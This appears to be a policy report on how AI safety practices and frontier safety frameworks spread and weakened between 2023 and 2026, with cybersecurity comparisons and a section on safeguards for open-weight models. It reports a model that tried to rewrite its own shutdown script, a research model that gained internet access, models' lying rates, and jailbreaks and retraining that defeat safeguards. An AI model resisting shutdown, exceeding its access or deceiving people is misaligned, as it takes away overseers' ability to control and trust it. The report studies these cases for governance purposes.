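Vendors can also make multi-factor login compulsory. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, began requiring it of code contributors in 2023, and about 95% of those it asked had complied by early 2024. The data company Snowflake made it optional for customers. In 2024, criminals with stolen passwords tried to get into the accounts of about 165 of those customers. The accounts they entered lacked multi-factor login, and Snowflake later made it the default for people logging in to new accounts.

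The share of British businesses requiring two-factor login rose from 40% to 47% in a year, and from 35% to 43% among the smallest firms. The survey behind these figures doesn't show how much of the rise came from vendors' default settings, but defaults probably matter a lot to firms that don't choose software for its security. When asked about buying software, 38% of businesses said security wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies.

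### The slow repair of Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used for encryption. The flaw let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or the secret key behind its certificate. A corrected version was available the same day, and newspapers around the world covered the story.

In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues tracked the response to the Heartbleed flaw. They estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular sites with HTTPS were vulnerable at first. About 11% were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, and about 3% after two months. The largest sites fixed the flaw almost immediately. Nearly three years after the announcement, the search engine Shodan still found about 200,000 vulnerable systems.

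Even sites that installed the update often failed to complete the repair. An attacker might already have copied a site's secret key, so its owner also needed a new certificate with a new key. Only about 10% of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those reused the old key, so a stolen copy would still work. StartCom, which gave its certificates away, charged owners to cancel them.

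The researchers also ran an experiment in which they emailed the operators of some systems that were still vulnerable and delayed writing to the others. Over the next eight days, 39.5% of the first group repaired the flaw, compared with 26.8% of the second. Emailing operators directly therefore helped, even after weeks of publicity, but most of those emailed still hadn't repaired the flaw after eight days.

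Many servers and devices had no automatic updates, and no large company could cut off those that stayed vulnerable. The NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

### Whether networks kept a routing pledge

Internet providers tell one another which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can send traffic to the wrong place. In 2014, network operators and the Internet Society, a nonprofit, launched a voluntary pledge called MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security). Members promise, among other things, to register their own routes in public databases and to block false announcements from their customers. Outsiders can observe much of what members do, so MANRS is an unusually good test of whether firms keep the pledges they sign.

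*Mind Your MANRS* (2022), by Ben Du and colleagues, found that most member networks kept the pledge, with more than 95% meeting the registration requirement and more than 83% meeting the filtering requirement. Members were also more likely than non-members to follow the recommended practices, though the pledge didn't necessarily cause the difference, since careful networks may have been more likely to join.

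The results were worse for another practice, blocking outgoing traffic with a forged source address. Attackers use such traffic to flood their victims' networks. Registering routes helps to protect a provider's own traffic, but blocking forged addresses protects other people's networks and brings the provider almost no benefit. In 2019, Matthew Luckie and colleagues studied tests by volunteers who ran measurement software on their own connections. They found little sign that MANRS members blocked forged addresses more reliably than other providers did.

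A firm can adopt DMARC by publishing a record, or MANRS by signing a pledge, and outsiders can then check whether it follows through. They can read the domain's email policy and observe the network's routing announcements. For most AI safety practices, they can see only the published document.

### Lower costs and safer defaults for AI

Three changes spread these practices, each addressing a different obstacle. Making a protection cheaper and easier to adopt helps firms that want it but can't spare the money or effort. Turning it on by default reaches firms that would never get round to it, and a gatekeeper's requirement gives firms that see no benefit a reason to adopt it.

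AI developers can already make some safety practices easier for others to adopt. Free testing tools such as Inspect are available, and Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. A small company that runs DeepSeek's or Mistral's models on its own servers could install one of these filters instead of building its own.

Most lagging developers aren't below the poverty line in Nather's financial sense. Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025, and Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China. But lagging developers may still lack biologists who can judge whether an answer is dangerous. A shared testing service could help, much as Let's Encrypt took over work that every website had once done separately. However, Let's Encrypt could automate its checks almost completely, while a biological test needs new expert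 judgment for each new generation of models.

The security poverty line is more relevant to businesses that use AI than to those that build it. Among British firms that had adopted AI or were considering it, only 24% had security practices for its risks. Few businesses that use AI will compare filters, so they will mostly use whichever ones their supplier turns on.

In January 2025, Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its Azure cloud service. Microsoft said it had tested the model for safety, and it turned on its own content filter by default, though customers could turn it off. Amazon also offered R1 but only recommended its filter. A cloud company can therefore add a safeguard to a model from a developer that lags on safety without that developer's cooperation, at least for customers who use the model through that cloud.

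### Possible gatekeepers for AI

Cloud companies could go further and refuse to host a model whose developer hadn't published safety tests. Their usual terms put the duty on the customer by forbidding illegal and harmful uses, but don't require a frontier safety framework. The largest clouds belong to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Alibaba, which all develop models. If one of them refused a rival's model on safety grounds, the rival could plausibly accuse it of protecting its own business.

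Model repositories reach open-weight developers more directly. The largest, Hugging Face, scans uploaded files for malicious code and removes content that breaks its rules. It also encourages model cards, but developers can upload models without them, and no rule requires developers to test for biological or cyber risk before uploading. A rule that popular models must have a completed card would be easy to check. But Hugging Face would risk losing developers to other repositories, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

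App stores have stronger rules, but they address different dangers. Since 2024, Google Play has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. In November 2025, Apple began requiring apps to get permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. After people used Grok to make sexualised pictures in January 2026, three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove Grok from their stores. None of these measures addresses whether a developer tested if its model could help with weapons.

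An app store also can't control access to a model outside its app. In January 2025, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy after the country's privacy regulator began asking questions, but anyone there could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face.

Insurers already act as gatekeepers for ordinary cybersecurity. In interviews for the British survey, one charity said that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without Cyber Essentials. Another was considering the stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, as "a means to an end" rather than because it found the standard useful, which is how gatekeepers can produce decoupling. Pressure from customers also grew, as the share of large businesses that required Cyber Essentials of their suppliers rose from 10% to 26% in a year. Over the same period, the share that held the certificate themselves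 rose from 21% to 35%. These figures are rough because the sample included only 155 large businesses.

Some insurers have moved away from AI risk instead of setting conditions for covering it. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced forms that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies starting in January 2026. A startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers cover for AI agents that pass an audit against its own standard, which could influence companies that sell agents to businesses. But an insurer can't price a pandemic from past claims or pay for one, so it has little reason to examine a developer's biological tests closely.

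### Where the comparison with cybersecurity fails

Gmail can check a DMARC record in a fraction of a second, and Chrome can immediately detect whether a connection is encrypted. A model repository has no automatic way to check whether a developer's biologists asked a model good questions when they tested it. To check more than paperwork, a gatekeeper would need expert evaluators and would have to wait for their results before accepting a model.

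Website owners and employees also have little reason to remove the protections a vendor gives them, whereas a person who wants to misuse an open-weight model has a strong reason to switch off its filter. Safer defaults would therefore reduce accidents and casual misuse by ordinary customers but do little against someone determined to cause harm.

Gmail and Chrome also had power over companies because companies couldn't easily reach customers without them. But an AI developer can distribute model weights without a gatekeeper. Mistral released its first model in September 2023 by posting a link to a file-sharing network, where no host could take the model down. If a repository refused to host a model, the developer would still lose publicity and convenience, which matter to a company that wants business customers.

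Cybersecurity's gatekeepers got results quickly once they acted. Bulk senders had ignored DMARC for more than ten years, but Google and Yahoo gave them about four months' notice and got a large response within the year. If Hugging Face required a model card with a section on dangerous capabilities, most developers could comply within days. Some would write only that they had run no tests, much like setting a DMARC policy of "none", but even that would give downloaders and rival developers a plain statement that many releases now lack.

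## How frontier safety frameworks spread and weakened, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first AI safety framework on 19 September 2023, when no gatekeeper required developers to publish one. Eleven other developers still followed within about a year and a half. But a developer can usually rewrite its own framework when it becomes inconvenient, and several have.

### From one framework to thirteen

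The table shows when each company first published a framework.

| Date | Companies | Running total | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 | METR had introduced the idea earlier that year |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 | Britain had hosted the first AI safety summit in November |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 | The Seoul summit opened a few days later |
| Mid-2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 | Companies had made the Seoul pledge |
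| Early 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Nvidia | 12 | The pledge fell due at the Paris summit in February |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek | At least 13 | An outside evaluation of a DeepSeek model had just appeared |

Sixteen companies made the Seoul pledge, and 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. Three of the twenty already had a framework when the summit opened, and nine of the other seventeen had published one by early 2025.

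METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from about December 2025, names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu (Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026.

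These gaps matter more at Mistral, MiniMax and Z.ai, which still train models that many people use, than at Inflection and 01.AI. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit, and 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025.

### What prompted each wave

Anthropic (2026) credits its own example for OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting similar frameworks within a few months. The order of events fits that account, but METR had introduced the idea before any of the three companies published, and the British government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. OpenAI announced that October that it was writing a framework, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic, just before the next summit. Both companies could have been responding to METR's proposal and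 the summits rather than copying Anthropic.

The Seoul pledge had a clearer effect. Nine companies published their first framework in the nine months or so between the Seoul and Paris summits, seven of them around the pledge's deadline. Gradual imitation would hardly have produced such a cluster, so the deadline must have affected when companies published, though some might have published later without it. The eight signatories that missed the deadline suffered no obvious penalty, so the pledge probably worked best on companies that already meant to comply.

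A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frontier safety frameworks had more than doubled that year. Nearly all of that growth came in the first few weeks. Adoption then stalled for the rest of the year, even though California passed a law on frameworks and European duties began to apply.

Legal deadlines seem to have changed existing frameworks more than they produced new ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI already had frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute reports that they published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached.

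DeepSeek had not joined the Seoul pledge. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, hoped that more Chinese companies would sign it in Paris. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies had joined a domestic safety pledge, but it set no date for publishing a framework, and DeepSeek took two years to produce one.

程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced slowdowns on the Tuesday, two days before DeepSeek published its policy. Two days is too short to write a 12-page policy and set up a committee, so those announcements can't have prompted it. A likelier influence is the safety organisation Concordia AI, which DeepSeek had commissioned to evaluate its V4-Pro model.

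Concordia published its results on 25 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's service-level safeguards, and in 12% with them. DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so DeepSeek may have got the idea of a framework partly from Chinese specialists rather than directly from an American rival. If so, American pledges and grades would be poor predictors of which Chinese company will adopt a framework next.

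### The "race to the top"

Anthropic had hoped from the start that other companies would copy it. It calls this a "race to the top", in which developers have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. Its account of that plan can be set out as five premises:

1. A public promise makes the company that gives it build safeguards sooner.
2. Other developers introduce similar policies.
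3. Those policies become industry standards or shape laws.
4. When a model reaches a dangerous threshold, the evidence helps persuade other companies and governments to act.
5. By the time the necessary safeguards are too demanding for one company, governments are ready to coordinate them.

Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the first three had largely held. It developed classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers to meet ASL-3, its standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025. Outsiders can't check how much later the classifiers would have arrived without the policy.

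There is better evidence that this practice spread. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. All three had therefore implemented the practice as well as adopted it. But they are the three companies with the highest safety grades, so their example is weak evidence of whether laggards will follow.

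Company frameworks did influence legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a British research centre, calls these frameworks a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills and finds that modest bills resembling industry practice became law, while the most demanding failed. This supports Anthropic's argument, but it also suggests that legislators are unlikely to require a practice that no company has adopted.

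The other two premises held up poorly. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be clear enough to alarm people, but found its models in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

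Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models may be impossible without government help. For example, the research institute RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND judges that this level isn't currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Critics doubt that companies have any incentive to strengthen their safety policies. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard these policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Gallagher treats later events as confirming this prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which discusses the findings of the Midas Project,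 a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies.

The incentives probably differ from practice to practice. Publishing a framework costs little and can impress governments, employees and business customers. A classifier costs more, but the company can still sell the model. A company that pauses for a long time could lose its place at the frontier. A race to the top could therefore spread frameworks and classifiers but not pauses, which is roughly what happened.

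### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it.

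Anthropic gave three main reasons: nobody could say clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. It could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise to pause before learning how much keeping it would set the company back.

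Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reports the remark). His colleague Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's tests less trustworthy, because the people who interpret them know that an alarming result would stop the company's work.

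The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions. METR's critical review in October 2026 suggests that the requirement for outside review has had some substance.

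An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that involve competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It clearly leads in highly capable models | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at that level has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes |
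| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies have similar models and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

The last row of the table contains an unusual formal promise by Anthropic to copy better practices from rivals. A company that kept such a promise would move towards the peer ceiling one practice at a time. But the promise depends on Anthropic having strong evidence of what its competitors do, and most companies keep the details of their safeguards private.

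The change hurt Anthropic's credibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some had concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. A policy without a unilateral pause is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards couldn't keep its risks below the company's own limits.

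### Revisions at Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind published version 2 of its framework in February 2025 and version 3 that September. Version 3 adds a threshold for harmful manipulation, covers in more detail models that might resist human control, and extends safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses. The Future of Life Institute credited the company with these additions but also listed it among those that had backed away from pausing.

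At least one threshold became harder for outsiders to apply. In version 2, a model reached the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help a poorly resourced person with scientific procedures and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. In version 3, it must give people with low to medium resources enough help in "reference scenarios" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A reader can't apply the new wording without knowing the scenarios and what counts as severe, though it may suit a careful risk model better. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker commitment.

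xAI's revision is difficult to classify for a different reason. Its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, Gallagher reports, and the fuller version arrived in August, six months late. The August version contained a clear rule based on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. If a model lied more than 50% of the time, xAI wouldn't deploy it.

A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because it was a coding model. Gallagher replies that a model that acts on its own as a programmer may pose a greater danger of escaping control. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

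A 50% limit is very lenient, since a model that lied in almost half of the tests would pass. The August version was still more specific than the draft. If xAI had not published a number, outsiders could not have seen that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit.

Companies can also loosen a rule by reinterpreting it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework seemed to require any model at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to cover only models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler thought the original wording was clear.

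That same month, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, whose score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings a material improvement. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the earlier model still applied, then that Google had done additional ones, which it hadn't published. No independent body had the authority to settle the question before release in either case.

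### Whether a revision is learning or retreat

Some revisions improve a framework. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval made teams spend time running tests that they could have spent improving them. The same revision removed some fixed testing rules, which Anthropic said new research could make outdated, and added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research. A company that couldn't revise its framework would still have to use testing methods from 2023 on its 2026 models.

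Other changes are harder to judge. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that widespread misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it first put ASL-3 into use, so outsiders may wonder whether difficulty in meeting the old standard influenced the decision.

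A company may weaken a safeguard because its view of the danger has changed or because of its competitors. Evidence that a threat is smaller than expected justifies a weaker safeguard. A rival's carelessness doesn't make the company's own model any safer, though it may reduce how much good a pause would do. Anthropic had both kinds of reason in February 2026. It had learned from experience that thresholds were hard to measure, while its fear of being overtaken had been foreseeable in 2023.

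A series of changes that each look sensible can leave a company in a dangerous position. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. NASA's managers broke no rules and believed the shuttle would survive.

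AI developers could drift in the same way if every model released without a disaster made the next one easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger* and their two other cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster. Many organisations relax a rule and suffer no harm, and some of those rules were probably unnecessary.

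Drift is easier to spot when developers publish their reasons for changing a framework. California's SB 53 requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anthropic was already doing much the same, and METR's page of *Published company policies* lists eight dated versions of Anthropic's policy up to May 2026, plus a version 3.4. But Gallagher notes that Anthropic also wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with the law. The law therefore binds Anthropic only to vague promises, and the detailed ones remain voluntary.

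### Clauses that link one company's rules to another's

A *relative-risk clause* lets a developer relax safeguards or release a model because rivals' models already pose similar risk. OpenAI added one in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and it must remain more protective than the other developer.

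Other companies also take rivals into account, in different ways. Google DeepMind has warned that whether it adopts its own framework may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar measures. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that gives the same help as a rival's might therefore not reach them. DeepSeek decides how much scrutiny a model needs by comparing it with the strongest models already available.

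Such a clause can raise the accepted level of risk even if every company follows it honestly. Suppose a developer may release a model that is up to 5% riskier than the riskiest one available, and each new release uses the full allowance. If the first model has a risk of 100, the next may have 105 and the one after that 110.25. After $n$ releases the accepted level is

$$100 \times 1.05^n$$

Ten releases raise it by 63%. If the developers had compared each model with the original, the limit would have stayed at 105.

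| Releases | Increase when each is compared with the riskiest model available | Increase when each is compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 28% | 5% |
| 10 | 63% | 5% |
| 20 | 165% | 5% |

No single company in this example looks reckless, since each adds only 5% to what the public already faces. The tenth company can also truthfully say that nine others did the same.

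Removing the allowance wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because nobody can measure these risks precisely. Suppose ten developers in turn try to match the riskiest model exactly, and half end up 5% above it and half 5% below. The five that are too low leave the limit where it was, but each of the five that are too high raises it for the next developer, so the limit still rises by 28% overall.

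The process would be less regular than in the example. Companies don't measure risk on a single scale, and they may not use their full allowance. The level can also fall if a developer improves its safeguards or withdraws a hosted model. But an open-weight model stays available once people have copied it, so it could remain the standard of comparison for years.

There is a serious case for these clauses. The Frontier Model Forum worries that fixed thresholds would penalise careful companies, and the public might gain little from their caution. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, a company that withholds its own prevents very little harm and denies its customers something useful.

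This argument is strongest when the two models are substitutes. But a person who fails to get help from one model may get it from another, so ten equally risky models can be more dangerous than one. A company also has an incentive to believe its rivals are careless if that belief lets it launch its own model. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry.

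Some comparisons avoid the problem by using a baseline that a rival's release doesn't change. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares expected harm with what would be expected in a world without generative AI. An OpenAI model would still count as High after a careless rival's launch, though the company could loosen the safeguards that go with that rating.

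Companies can also link their rules in the opposite direction. Anthropic, for example, promises to match its competitors if all of them have strong safeguards. This promise gets stronger as safety practices spread, but it no longer applies if even one competitor is careless, which gives the developer near the frontier with the weakest safeguards more influence over everyone's safety than the one with the strongest.

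### Stronger practices in 2026

While promises to pause weakened, some practices inside companies became stricter. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it would write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It also introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

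These reviews address the Future of Life Institute's earlier criticism that OpenAI checked the risks of internal use too late. The September incident may have mattered more than the criticism, since it gave the company direct evidence of the danger. Safety cases were also already spreading. Anthropic drew on the method when it revised its policy in October 2024, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework applied it to some internal uses. OpenAI's adoption is therefore a fairly good example of diffusion among leading companies, though the evidence doesn't show whom it copied.

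刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 so it could improve its protections. It isn't clear that any rule required the delay. Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, the company carried out a limited pause anyway, which is the reverse of decoupling. But a company that delays voluntarily can decide not to next time, and outsiders can't check how Anthropic used the extra weeks.

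China's developers were also under growing pressure. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column published two days before DeepSeek's policy, argued that it was becoming harder for them to treat safety as a side issue.

Leaders of the top companies increasingly say that voluntary action isn't enough. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these statements were all heavily conditional. Companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify, and nobody offered to stop first.

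By late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for binding rules. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block dangerous training. It also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition.

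Amodei's request is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February. A law that applied to every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing, and with it the main argument for relative-risk clauses. Such a law might also suit Anthropic commercially, so his call for it is weak evidence of the company's motives. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are somewhat better evidence, because both companies gave up time while their competitors could keep working.

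## Which safety practices work when model weights are public

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work on models that they could still restrict or switch off after launch. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up those powers at release. Many safeguards in an ordinary framework assume that the developer runs the model, so an open-weight developer that copied Anthropic's framework word for word would be promising things it couldn't do.

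### Practices that survive the download

| Practice | When the developer hosts the model | When anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Works | Works until release, then has no purpose for that model |
| Filters on requests and answers | Work | Work only on the developer's own service |
| Monitoring how people use the model | Works | Works only on the developer's own service |
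| Closing accounts | Works | Doesn't stop anyone from running a copy |
| Withdrawing or correcting the model | Works | Leaves existing copies unchanged |
| Training the model to refuse | Works, with filters as a backup | Comes with the download, but users can undo it |
| Testing before release | Works | Works, but has to cover modified versions |
| Filtering the training data | Works | Works, and is hard to undo |
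| Training that resists modification | Adds little, since users can't change the weights | Could help, but is unreliable so far |
| Phased release | Works | Works until the weights become public |
| Holding the model back | Works | Works |

A thief has no reason to steal a model that anyone can download. Security still matters before release, because a stolen early version may lack the safeguards planned for the final one. It also matters when a developer keeps a stronger version private. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of M4, which gives thieves a reason to steal the unrestricted version.

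Most of the safety practices that stop working when weights are public are those that let a developer correct a mistake after release. In a made-up example, two developers release equally capable models, and both have missed the same dangerous ability. One hosts its model, notices misuse after two months and blocks it. The other has published its weights and can't block misuse, so its model stays useful to criminals for two years. An open-weight developer therefore needs better tests before release than a company that hosts its model.

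Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives an idea of how much protection is lost when people download a model's weights. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed the fee in advance, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia's testers used jailbreaks adapted to its defences. DeepSeek's service-level filters improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Those filters don't apply to downloaded weights, so the loss of protection is greatest in biology, where misuse could kill the most people.

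The true loss may be larger, because Concordia tested the model through an API with its trained refusals in place, while someone with the weights can also retrain the model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model trained to refuse a question may still contain the answer, and retraining can make the model give it. Filtering most material on a subject out of the training data leaves little information in the model for retraining to recover.

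In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. To filter the data, they used a keyword search to find documents that might contain such knowledge, then a classifier to select which of them to remove. This took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about biological threats, but about as well on other subjects. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the missing material as models with earlier kinds of safeguards.

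The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. They were also small by the standards of 2026, and a larger model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology. Filtering probably works better against harms that depend on specialised facts than against habits such as lying, which a model can learn from almost any kind of text.

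Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than biology because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro without losing general coding skill. If that is right, filtering works more widely than *Deep Ignorance* showed, but someone outside the company needs to measure how much hacking ability remains.

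Developers that host their models can also filter training data, and they can carry the practice from one of their own products to another. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of GPT-4o's training data and reused the filter for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025.

Outsiders can rarely check what a developer has filtered. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave DeepSeek a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its training data. DeepSeek had mentioned public web pages, e-books and licensed material, but such a general list doesn't show whether the company removed anything dangerous from those sources.

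### Training that resists modification

Researchers have also tried to make safeguards that survive retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker's retraining while training a model, and adjusted its weights so that the simulated attacks would fail. The safeguards survived hundreds of steps of real retraining.

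Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues soon re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat both. In some cases a different random starting point was enough. The original tests were honest but covered too few kinds of attack. An attacker can try many times in private and needs to succeed only once, after which others can download the altered copy.

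A developer could therefore adopt tamper-resistant training in good faith and pass its own tests without protecting anyone. The evidence for data filtering is stronger, but O'Brien and colleagues tested it against attackers who could retrain the model only a limited amount, and a well-funded group might not face that limit.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If users can remove a safeguard, a developer can test what the model would do without it, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

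Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Acting as a skilled attacker would, they retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests but did not greatly advance what people could already download. OpenAI concluded that even an altered gpt-oss would not reach High, and released the original model.

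This test is much more informative than asking the finished model dangerous questions. OpenAI's staff are better at training models than nearly any criminal group, so their failure to reach the threshold was good evidence about what others could do at the time. OpenAI also sent the work to outside experts and acted on about half of their recommendations.

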